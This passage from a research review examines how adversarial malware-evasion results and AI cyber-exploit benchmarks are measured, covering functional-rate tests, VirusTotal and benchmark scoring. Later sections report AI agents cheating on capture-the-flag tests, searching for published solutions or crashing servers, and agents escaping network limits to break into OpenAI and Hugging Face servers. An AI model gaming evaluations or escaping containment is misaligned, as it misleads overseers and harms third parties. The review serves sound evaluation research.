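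Changing only feature vectors can also save less time than a ratio of 22,650 suggests. At 45.3 seconds each, the 1,500 altered programs that raised the Windows detector to 95.2% would take about nineteen hours to make. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* needed only 1,033 examples, taken from attacks designed to preserve function. Training on them raised the share of attacks that its tree-based detectors withstood from between 73.5% and 81% to about 95%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

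Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic samples help when they move in the same direction as realistic ones and about as far. They measured direction on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The Windows vectors scored 0.39 against the real programs, while the two botnet attacks scored between 0.88 and 0.97 against each other. The film review results fit this explanation less well. The team hardened a classifier on misspelled words and attacked it with synonyms. The two kinds of change scored 0.89 and moved the text about equally far, but training on misspellings gave only about a third of the protection that training on synonyms did. They attribute the gap to the misspelled reviews clustering in a few places while the reviews with synonyms spread more widely.

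The explanation comes from these same three cases, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. It is also awkward to use, because a team can measure how closely its vectors resemble real attacks only if it already has some.

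## Experiments that build working files and test them

Some researchers alter a real program, not just its feature vector, which gives them a file they can try to run. Their tests of whether the file still works vary widely. Some only check that it is well formed, while others run it alongside the original and compare what the two programs do. The share of altered files that pass is called the functional rate. For the same attack, it has gone from 100% under one test to zero under a slightly stricter one.

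### What each test can miss

Android apps show the levels clearly, because an altered app has to go through several stages before it can do anything on a phone.

| Test | What the tester confirms | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | The software produces a complete app package | A phone may reject it |
| Install | A phone or emulator accepts the package | Nobody has opened the app |
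| Launch | The app opens and does not crash | Errors in parts the tester never reached |
| Error log | The system records no fatal error during use | The harmful part may silently do nothing |
| Behaviour | The app calls the same monitored system functions as the original | Anything the tester did not record or trigger |

In engineering, a smoke test is a quick check that nothing is obviously broken. Scano and colleagues use the term for the first two levels. They reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that two teams stopped at rebuilding and none compared recorded behaviour.

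A file can pass one level and fail the next for mundane reasons. Ling and colleagues give the example of flipping a single byte in the data that a Windows program needs. The format is still correct, but the program will very likely crash when it tries to load that data. The difference between the last two levels is harder to notice in malware than in ordinary software. A user soon notices when a calculator stops giving correct answers. Malware often works in the background and shows nothing on the screen or in the log, so an app that can no longer steal messages can still pass the first four levels.

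Comparing behaviour is hard because a program rarely does exactly the same thing twice. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) ran each Windows file three times before and three times after a change. They counted a recorded feature as unchanged if the runs agreed by at least 95%, a margin they chose so that unmodified files would reliably match themselves. *LLMalMorph* (2025), in which a language model rewrote parts of ten malware programs, counts a variant as functional if its similarity score is at least 0.96. The researchers chose that figure after comparing sandbox reports (records of what a program does in an isolated test environment) for some variants and their originals. Both cutoffs are reasonable, but a different cutoff could give a different functional rate for the same files.

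Scano and colleagues built the strictest of the Android tests. They used a physical phone because some malware detects when it is running on an emulator and some apps cannot run on one. One program explored the screens of the original and altered apps in the same way, for four minutes each, while another recorded calls to security-relevant system functions, such as storage and networking functions. An altered app passed if it caused no fatal error, none of the added code ran, and every function recorded for the original was also recorded for the altered app. However, some malware waits a week, or waits for an instruction from its operator, before doing anything harmful, so an altered version whose harmful code no longer worked would still pass a four-minute test.

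### The 2020 Android attack

Pierazzi and colleagues' 2020 conference paper, which sets out their theory of side effects, also reports a large experiment. They collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones, and trained two classifiers on part of them: Drebin and a version of it hardened against attack. They then added parts to the malicious test apps that each classifier had caught, 5,330 for Drebin and 4,108 for the hardened version. They attacked each classifier twice, once aiming just to cross the boundary into the benign region and once aiming to land well inside it.

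Every altered app Pierazzi and colleagues managed to build evaded its target classifier. Most took less than 100 seconds to make, and the slowest took about 33 minutes. They concluded that they could generate thousands of realistic apps, and that criminals might plausibly offer evasive malware as a service.

The 100% evasion rate excludes apps that failed during building. The share that built successfully ranged from 73.3% to 89.5% across the four settings, according to an appendix. Pierazzi and colleagues excluded the failures because they came from bugs in a research tool, not a flaw in the idea. That is fair if the question is whether such an attack can exist, but a criminal would also want to know how many apps would build successfully. On these figures, a criminal starting with 1,000 malicious apps would end up with between 733 and 895.

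The larger uncertainty is whether the altered apps still worked. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that the apps kept their behaviour because the added parts never run. They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, but conceded that this could not explore every path through an app. They called it a smoke test, and it roughly reaches the launch level in the table above. So in 2020 there was good evidence that the altered apps evaded the classifiers and some evidence that they started, but the claim that they still did harm rested on the argument about the added parts.

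### The re-test in 2026

Scano and colleagues ran the 2020 code on 100 malicious apps from the same collection. It built 4 altered apps against Drebin and none against the hardened version. All 4 installed, but none ran.

They traced the low number to an incompatibility between two pieces of software and made a small repair, after which all 100 apps built and installed. They ran 50 of these, and all 50 failed at start-up because Android could not verify some of the added parts. After a second repair, all 50 ran without a fatal error. The results table lists 32 of them as matching the behaviour of the original, but the text gives 38, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%.

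Scano and colleagues put three other attacks through the same tests, including their own, DroidBreaker.

| Attack | Installed | No fatal error | Behaviour matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
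| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker (2026) | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The second row is the clearest evidence against relying on smoke tests. A team that only checked that the apps installed would have reported a functional rate of 100% for an attack that produced no working apps.

In the third row, at least 12 of the 50 apps did not behave as before. This counts against the argument from construction, by which an app's behavior should stay the same if the added parts never run. Scano and colleagues explain that the additions still affected how the apps ran, so some of the original apps' system calls never happened.

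The re-testers got no usable app from ADE when they applied it to their own collection, so they tested 50 altered apps that its creators had published. Thirty of these crashed, although published examples would presumably show the method at its best.

### How fair was the re-test?

One objection is that old research code often stops working when the software around it changes. The 2020 attack was sensitive to the versions of several Android tools. Scano and colleagues contacted the original researchers, tried several combinations and kept the one that worked best. But their phone ran Android 11, which Google released after the original experiment. Pierazzi and colleagues reported that their altered apps had started on an emulator, so the start-up failures may come from checks that an older version of Android lacked or applied less strictly. If so, the 0 of 50 result is weak evidence about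 what happened in the original experiment.

The failure of the released code to produce any working apps is also weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do now. Scano and colleagues got at least 32 working apps after two modest repairs, which a determined criminal with programming skills could presumably make too. The row with both repairs is therefore more useful for judging the threat than the rows above it. Scano and colleagues call earlier attacks of this kind "largely impractical", by which they mostly mean that the apps cannot be rebuilt reliably. That description fits the code as released, but it is too harsh for an attack that built all 100 apps after one repair and, after a second, preserved the behaviour of about two thirds of those tested.

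The samples are also small. A result of 28 successes in 50 is consistent with a true functional rate of about 42% to 69% (a 95% confidence interval), and 32 in 50 with about 50% to 76%. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether AdvDroidZero or the repaired 2020 attack breaks more apps. Chance would not explain the difference between the extremes, which are ADE at about 8% to 29% and DroidBreaker at about 81% to 97%.

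Scano and colleagues designed the test that their own method, DroidBreaker, passed more often than its rivals. People tend to spend longer fixing their own code than a competitor's. To their credit, Scano and colleagues repaired the 2020 attack when they could have just reported 0 of 4, and they counted all of DroidBreaker's failures against it. Two of its four failures were apps that break when taken apart and rebuilt, even with no changes. They blamed the other two on the software that records system calls. If that software made errors on two of DroidBreaker's apps, it may have made errors on a few of the others too, so the rivals' true rates could be slightly higher than those in the table. A repeat by a team with no attack of its own would be more informative than further argument about these 50 apps.

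### Correcting an evasion rate

Evasion rates include files that no longer work, so the obvious correction is to multiply them by the functional rate. AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin with 84% of its apps, and 56% of the apps tested still behaved as the originals did:

0.84 × 0.56 ≈ 0.47

Scano and colleagues give 48%. Most of their other corrected figures for this attack also fit a rate of about 57%, so they probably rounded an average over two collections of apps. Either way, the correction removes nearly half of the reported success.

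The multiplication assumes that apps that evade the detector are as likely to work as apps that don't. Suppose that, of 100 altered apps, 84 evade and 56 work. Under that assumption, about 47 do both. But the number could be as low as 40, if all 16 apps that fail to evade are working ones, or as high as 56, if every working app evades. So even when both rates are known exactly, the share of apps that do both could be anywhere from 40% to 56%.

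An app that needs more alteration to evade the detector has more chances to break, so heavily modified apps may be less likely to still work. AdvDroidZero modified an average of 3,817 components per app in one collection and 9,317 in the other, but Scano and colleagues applied a single functional rate to both. I would guess that this overstates the attack's effectiveness on the second collection and understates it on the first.

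The small sample adds uncertainty. If the true functional rate is between 42% and 69%, the corrected evasion rate is about 36% to 58%, even assuming independence.

The figure may need to be reduced further. Only 66 of AdvDroidZero's 100 apps passed the smoke test, yet 42 of the 50 used in later tests ran without a fatal error. If those 50 had been drawn at random from all 100, only about 33 would have installed, so they almost certainly came from the apps that had already passed. Unless the 84% already excludes apps that could not install, the corrected figure should be about 31% (0.84 × 0.66 × 0.56).

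The correction is also only as accurate as the functional test behind it. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) evaluates a Windows malware defence against attacks that it describes as preserving function. The checks covered file properties such as section layout and the table of imported functions, and 92.4% of the altered files passed. The raw evasion rate was 29.3% and the reported overall success rate was 24.9%. Multiplying the raw rate by 92.4% once gives 27.1%, and doing so twice gives 25.0%. Every row of the results table fits the double multiplication, so the researchers seem to have applied the discount twice, which would make the reported success rate too low. But a well-formed file may not run, so 92.4% probably overstates the share of files that still worked, which would make the success rate too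 high. The table alone is not enough to determine which error is larger.

The correction lowers DroidBreaker's evasion rate much less, from 94% to 86% against Drebin and from 85% to 78% against the most resistant detector. Building a working file that evades these classifiers is difficult, but a careful team can do it most of the time.

The same experiments compared DroidBreaker with an attack that changed only the feature vectors. When the attacker could see inside the classifier, both always evaded Drebin and its hardened version. Both changed an average of 1.0 features to evade Drebin and 6.2 to evade the hardened version, while the repaired 2020 attack changed 20.7 and 26.6. For these two classifiers, the feature-space result correctly predicted that evasive files could exist and how few features the best method would need to change, so it would have been wrong to dismiss it because nobody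 had built a file. The 2020 attack changed far more features than that result suggested, because the parts it added changed many other features as a side effect.

### Evidence from Windows

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues trained a program to help Windows malware evade detection by choosing among changes that were supposed to preserve its function. They ran ten randomly chosen evasive files in a virtual machine, and eight worked properly. Ten files are too few for a reliable rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%), but the two failures show that the changes did not always preserve function.

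Anderson and colleagues had a plausible explanation. Some malware deliberately violates the official file format in ways that Windows tolerates. Software that follows the official format when editing can damage these files, even when the same edit is harmless in an ordinary program.

They also noticed that their editing software left recognisable marks on every file it changed. When they hardened a classifier by retraining it on altered ransomware, the evasion rate of new attacks fell from 12% to 8%. But the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the editing software, which a real attacker need not use. Experiments with real files avoid impossible vectors, but they can introduce artefacts of their own.

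Kozák and colleagues later measured how often individual changes break a program. They applied one change at a time to 100 harmless programs, using four tools, and compared behaviour before and after. The number of programs that still worked ranged from 4 to 100. For one type of change, nominally the same in all four tools, 4 programs still worked with the tool that Anderson and colleagues had released, 75 and 85 with two others, and 98 with the tool that Kozák and colleagues had written. So a list of "safe" changes is not enough to establish that files still work, because the result depends heavily on the software that makes the changes.

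Kozák and colleagues chose harmless programs because malware may behave differently when it detects a sandbox. This makes the comparison cleaner, but harmless programs are less likely to have the odd formats that Anderson and colleagues blamed for their failures, so the results may be too optimistic for malware. They also tested each change separately, whereas an evasive file may need several. In Kozák and colleagues' own tool, the two least reliable changes left 66 and 91 programs working. If the failures are independent, a program given both changes would still work about 60% of the time.

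Such testing was unusual. Of the 11 earlier studies that Kozák and colleagues list, three checked in a sandbox that their files still worked, and one checked by hand. They mark the other seven as having no empirical check, which is slightly harsh because one of them, by Anderson and colleagues, did run ten files. Among later work, *Tarallo*, an attack on detectors that watch what a program does, stands out for running its files repeatedly. The researchers ran each original and each altered version five times, for up to 300 seconds each time, and found that 89% kept their behaviour. An earlier team working on the same kind of detector had reported 100%.

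In a contest, someone other than the attacker can check whether the altered files work. In 2019 the security company Endgame and its partners gave entrants 50 malicious Windows files and three published classifiers to get past. The organisers ran submissions in a sandbox, and an altered file scored only if it still behaved like the original. Fabrício Ceschin and colleagues reported that their entry passed all 150 tests, one for each combination of file and classifier. The independent check makes this stronger evidence for the function claim than most papers provide. It is weaker evidence for the defence claim, because the entrants had copies of the classifiers to practise on and the classifiers ran without the other layers of a commercial product.

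### Scanner websites and installed protection

To get closer to real defences, researchers often upload their files to VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through about 70 commercial scanning engines and lists the results. Scano and colleagues uploaded 100 malicious Android apps before and after altering them. On average, 27% of the engines flagged an original app and 13% flagged an altered one.

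They also uploaded a control version of each app, with the same code but a different digital fingerprint, and 22% of the engines flagged it. So 5 points of the 14-point drop did not come from the changes to the app's contents. Those 5 points probably came from engines that recognise known files by their fingerprints. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed the whole drop to their attack.

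An attack can succeed far less often against commercial antivirus engines than against the classifier it was built to beat. Kozák and colleagues trained a program that evaded its target classifier with 53.84% of files. It evaded a different kind of classifier with 11.41% of files, and leading antivirus programs with an average of 2.31%. Random changes did better against the antivirus programs, at 11.65%. Anderson and colleagues had earlier found that, in three of their four groups of malware, randomly altered files had fewer detections on VirusTotal than files altered by their trained program. The trained programs had apparently learned techniques specific to the classifier they practised on.

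Even a good result on VirusTotal is weak evidence that a file would evade the protection on somebody's computer. Anderson and colleagues warn that the site does not represent the vendors' full detection platforms. According to Kozák and colleagues, modern antivirus programs combine the kind of file scan VirusTotal runs with analysis of what a program does when it runs, so a file that passes the scan may still be caught seconds after it starts. Vendors may also configure the site's engine differently from the one they sell, which could make the site stricter or more lenient than the product.

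An average over 70 engines also doesn't show how well a potential victim is protected, because most people have only one antivirus product. After alteration, about 9 of the 70 engines still flagged the typical app, so people using most of the other products might have been exposed. Scano and colleagues report that some major engines missed the majority of the altered apps, which is more worrying than the average. Still, 9 detections could be enough for the app to count as malicious under the rule used for the EMBER2024 dataset, which requires five unrelated products to agree.

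A file that few engines recognise today may be recognised by many next month, because security companies can obtain files uploaded to the site. A detection count from the day of upload shows how the engines handle a new file, which is useful to an attacker who plans to use it once and quickly, but it is a poor guide to how long the file would stay useful.

A direct test of deployed protection would need a computer with the full product installed and every layer switched on. The tester would run altered malware that is known to still work, and record whether any layer stops it before it does harm.

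## Capture-the-flag exercises and exploit benchmarks

The malware experiments test whether a program that already does harm can evade a detector. Breaking into a computer is a different problem, and most of the evidence on whether AI agents can do it comes from benchmarks, which test many models on a fixed set of tasks with set scoring rules. Five benchmarks come up often. They differ so much in what an agent receives and what it has to do to score that getting 20% on one can be harder than getting 90% on another.

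### What an agent receives and what counts as success

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the oldest of the five, draws 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. An agent gets a short description, some files and a machine loaded with standard security tools, from which it can reach any server it has to attack. It scores 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else. The measure of a task's difficulty is the time the first human team took to solve it in competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

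A capture-the-flag contestant knows that a solution exists because the organisers put it there. An intruder examining a company's software does not know whether it has an exploitable flaw, and may spend weeks on a program that has none.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the puzzles with 1,507 flaws that developers had already found and fixed in 188 open-source projects. The median codebase has about 387,000 lines. An agent receives the code from before the repair and a description of the flaw (median length 24 words), and has to write an input that triggers it. The input counts if it crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one, so an agent could score 100% without carrying out an attack. The researchers compile the programs with sanitizers, extra checks that halt a program when it mishandles memory, so some of these inputs might have no visible effect on a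 copy compiled without them.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a break-in. It uses 40 flaws in web applications, all with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The agent gets the address of a running application and must achieve any one of eight results, such as reading protected files, changing the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. Zhu and colleagues first reproduced an exploit for every flaw, which took 5 to 24 hours each, so they knew that every task was possible.

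Zhun Wang led the work on both CyberGym and ExploitGym. ExploitGym's 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with the kind of input that a CyberGym agent has to produce, and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission and fetches a flag.

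*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws, all in V8. The agent sees the developers' fix, which shows where the flaw was, but gets no input that triggers it. Lee and Brumley objected to pass-or-fail scoring because it would give zero both to a model that only crashes a program and to one that nearly takes it over. Their software instead checks 16 separate steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

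| Benchmark | The agent receives | Success means | Missing from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Description, files, sometimes a server | The correct flag | Doubt about whether a flaw exists |
| CyberGym | Unrepaired code, description | A crash that the repair prevents | Everything after the crash |
| CVE-Bench | Address of a web application, sometimes a description | One of eight harmful results | The rest of the victim's network |
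| ExploitGym | Code, description, an input that triggers the flaw | A flag reached through that flaw | Standard protections, in the main results |
| ExploitBench | Code, description, the repair | Up to 16 steps | The browser's outer sandbox, which would still confine the attacker's code |

In all five, nobody is watching the target, and an agent can fail noisily as often as its budget allows.

### Settings that change what a score means

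Teams can use the same benchmark but test agents under different conditions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking and defending agents, used 39 Cybench tasks, allowed three guesses at each flag and averaged three runs. Other teams use a subset of the tasks or let the agent search the web.

A description of the flaw makes the task much easier on some benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the CyberGym flaws when it had the descriptions and 3.5% when it had only the code. The 3.5% is a poor measure of its ability to find flaws, though, because an agent that found some other flaw got no credit. In the original CVE-Bench results, the description hardly mattered. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own methods, lists those results for five attempts as 10% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, a difference of one task in 40. Both settings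 are realistic. Attackers often have a description, because developers publish fixes before all their users have installed them.

Protections affect the results more. Modern systems, for example, shuffle the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Wang and colleagues switched such defences off for their main results, in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. When the researchers switched the standard protections back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

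The choice of flaws can matter more than both settings. With protections on, Mythos Preview ran its own code through 17 of ExploitGym's 185 flaws in the V8 browser engine (9%), but through 18 of the 41 in ExploitBench (44%). ExploitGym's rate was lower even though its agents had the advantage of an input that triggered the flaw. ExploitBench contains flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable, while ExploitGym includes many that may not be. Lee and Brumley also counted the best of three runs, each with up to 300 turns, while Wang and colleagues gave each task one run.

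### One attempt or many

Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task one time in ten, the probability that it fails 12 attempts in a row is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, so its pass@12 is about 72%. The same model can therefore score 10% or 72% on the same task, depending on which figure the evaluator reports. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, OpenAI reports pass@12 on its own capture-the-flag suite, while the AI Security Institute reports the average success rate of single attempts.

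The formula applies to a single task and can mislead when applied to an average over many. With descriptions, the first CVE-Bench agents solved 7% of tasks on one attempt and 12.5% with five, but the formula gives 30% for p = 0.07 and k = 5. The tasks probably varied widely in difficulty. For example, if agents had a 56% chance of solving each of five tasks and no chance on the other 35, they would solve an average of 7% of tasks on one attempt and about 12% with five. More attempts help only on tasks that a model can sometimes solve.

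Whether one attempt or twelve is the fairer measure depends on the attacker's situation. Someone working on their own copy of the software can keep trying and see when an attempt has worked, while an intruder on a monitored network may lose access after the first mistake.

### Scores in late 2026

Models now score near the maximum on most of these tests. In March 2025 the best CVE-Bench agents solved about one task in eight, even with five attempts. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on a subset of 34 of the 40 tasks. It had a single attempt and no descriptions, if OpenAI used the set-up that Epoch AI describes. On CyberGym the best score in the original 2025 experiments was 22%. In June 2026 Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated both CyberGym and Cybench. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found in May 2026 that only one publicly available model, GPT-5.5,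 could exploit a flaw to run its own code. It did so on one flaw out of 41, and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Four months later, in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's new model, reported that the model scored 100%, which requires running code through all 41 flaws.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models are so close to the maximum achievable score that their scores no longer distinguish them. That maximum is often below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited with protections off. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the whole set, but about 27% of the exploitable flaws if 65% of the set is exploitable.

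The CVE-Bench figure is also imperfect. OpenAI ran version 1.0, and auditors later found that its scoring accepted some results an agent could reach without using the intended flaw. The developers have since tightened the rules twice. The rise from 12.5% to 90% is much too large for loopholes to explain all of it, but they could account for the last few points.

### Epoch AI's combined index

When leading models score near the maximum on individual benchmarks, comparing them requires combining several. Epoch AI merged about fifteen into one index. Most of them test exploit building, and only one is explicitly about defence. The leading models' scores on the index rose roughly linearly from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) when Anthropic gave selected organisations access in April 2026, so a model with its score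 would have been expected around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

These intervals overlap, and 3 months ahead of trend would be much less remarkable than 13. But the whole interval lies above zero, and that is good evidence of a jump in what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI also explained part of the public disagreement over whether the model was special. Some sceptics were quoting results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which had scored about the same as GPT-5.5. Others were relying on benchmarks so close to saturation that a better model could hardly score higher.

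Much of the jump in the index came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the AI Security Institute's simulated networks and an Anthropic benchmark of smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), so any faults in these benchmarks also affect the index. Anthropic helped run the ExploitGym tests of its own model, which had a file of instructions that the other models lacked. The file may have helped a little, but it would hardly explain the model's 157 successes against 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Epoch AI was more cautious about the model's ability to find flaws in real software, which few benchmarks test.

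### How agents obtained their flags

Competitors publish their solutions after a contest, so an agent with internet access can sometimes look up the flag. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how often this happens. They gave 22 models web search and 30 minutes for each of 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Each model attempted the whole set three times, once with no rule against cheating, once with a plain instruction to solve the task legitimately, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that any of them meant automatic failure. A language model audited each of the 1,518 resulting records, a program searched it for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers dropped one model's run under the plain instruction because the model had mostly done nothing, which left 1,495 records.

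They counted searching for published solutions to the specific task as cheating, but not reading up on a technique. They also counted it as cheating to look for the answer in the testing software instead of attacking the target.

| Instruction | Passed | Passed with no sign of cheating | Share of passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Plain | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
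| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

Without a rule, 78 of 210 passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved nothing in that condition either.

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times, but the gap between the models' scores and their ability is smaller than that suggests. When told not to cheat, the same models solved 34–36% of the tasks cleanly, well above 26.1%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, passed 19 tasks with no rule against cheating, 8 of them cleanly, but passed 20 with the plain instruction not to cheat, all cleanly. It had been looking up answers to tasks it could do. Subtracting every cheated pass therefore underestimates the models' ability, and the true figure for these models is probably around 35%. Results for individual models are less certain because each model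 did each task once per condition. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 through chance.

### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits of Cybench had suggested that cheating was negligible. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reviewed past test records at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and estimated the rate at 0.3%. Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues later estimated it at 3.4%.

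Part of the gap arises because CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all attempts, including failures, while 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all attempts, 78 cheated passes in 506 is 15.4%. Unlike CAISI, Stein and colleagues counted cases as a share of passes, and found 16 among 464.

The definitions of cheating also differ. CAISI counted only attempts in which cheating had produced the answer, confirmed each case by hand and described its figure as a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues marked a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the solution, whether or not it found one. In some of their 78 passes, the agent may therefore have found nothing and solved the challenge itself.

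The agents also had different opportunities to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues supplied search tools and, in the first condition, set no rules, while other evaluators may have forbidden cheating by default. CAISI reviewed old records, mostly of older models, and confirmed only four cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, the two most capable OpenAI models in the set. It also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, so models were already trying to cheat in 2025. The cheating rate on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was higher, at 4.8%, because agents found they could bring down a server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the flaw.

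Each of the three percentages depends on what the evaluator allowed, so none is a general rate of cheating by AI agents. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every model it had examined tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff check the records behind its published results by hand and know of no successful cheat in those results. Asking the models would not have been enough, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

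### Flags without a visible exploit

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. They checked the traces to see whether each recovered flag appeared after the agent had visibly exploited the target. The share of flags that did ranged from 62% on Cybench to about 87% on the benchmark with the highest share.

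The remainder is not evidence of cheating. For 127 flags, the string first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers examined all 127 and judged that the model had worked out 115 by legitimate reasoning and recalled only nine from training. Milner and colleagues still excluded the 115 from their verified scores because the record showed no attack. Their stricter scoring lowered every model's result by between 17% and 23%. It also changed the ranking (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.60), which should worry people who use these scores to decide which model is the most dangerous.

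They also tested whether a simple keyword search could pick out the unsupported flags. The search matched 29.0% of them and 28.2% of the well-supported ones. The same command may be honest analysis in one task and a shortcut in another, so an auditor has to read what came before it.

Whether a shortcut should count depends on what the test is meant to measure. The AI Security Institute leaves internet access on in some tests because, it explains, a capable human attacker would have it. An attacker who finds a working exploit online will use it. But a copied exploit is weak evidence of uplift, and even weaker evidence that the system could exploit a flaw nobody has written about.

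Cheating can also be better evidence of skill than the exercise itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a benchmark used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions, and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as both a demonstration of offensive ability and a failure to contain a test. An evaluator would have to score those runs as invalid, even though the agents had done something harder than most exercises require.

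### Tasks with no published answer

The cleanest way to rule out copying is to use problems whose solutions are not public, which live competitions provide for a few days at a time. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite contests, and in one of the hardest of that year it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. No solutions had been published yet, so the models' skill at such puzzles was clearly real by late 2025. Milner and colleagues report a less favorable comparison using CTFusion, a benchmark built on live contests. Agents solved 14.4% of an older, reused set of challenges and 6.3% of live ones. The gap could be due to leaked solutions to the older challenges or to the live ones being harder.

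Heldt and colleagues extended the idea to software flaws in October 2026. They built five test environments, some around flaws they had reported privately and developers had not yet fixed, and tested seven combinations of model and agent software on them. A deterministic program graded the exploits and gave partial credit. Average attack scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 out of 1. On 209 flaws that were already public, three other systems succeeded on 161 to 201 (77% to 96%).

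The large difference between the public and private results does not measure the effect of leaked solutions, because the tests differed in other ways. On the public flaws, agents had crash reports to work from, and an attack passed if it reproduced the visible signs of the fault. The private tasks used different scoring rules and different models. Five environments, chosen because the researchers knew the software well, are also too few for a reliable ranking. The study shows that some systems could attack flaws with no public write-up, and that a score above 90% on old flaws does not predict how well an agent will do on new ones.

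GPT-6 Astra's results raise the same question. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Developers had published repairs for the original flaws, and sometimes accounts of how to exploit them. Some of this material may have been in the newer model's training data, in which case the 100% partly reflects memory. The score may also have dropped because the replacement flaws are harder. The 39% is probably the better guide to how the model would do on an unfamiliar flaw, and it is still a high score for work that few human specialists can do.

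### Why scores can also be too low

Leaked answers raise scores, but several other things lower them, the simplest being a limited budget. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $3, while Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost an average of $204. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per flaw instead of two, it kept finding new exploits with no clear sign of levelling off, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within half an hour. A tight budget therefore understates a strong model's ability more than a weak one's.

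The software around the model also affects results, in ways that are hard to predict. On CVE-Bench, an agent designed for Cybench solved 2.5% of tasks, while a team of agents with specialised tools solved 13%. Lee and Brumley interrupted models with reminders to submit partial work and not to stop early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 built the first real components of an exploit for 22 flaws, up from 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 8, down from 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.

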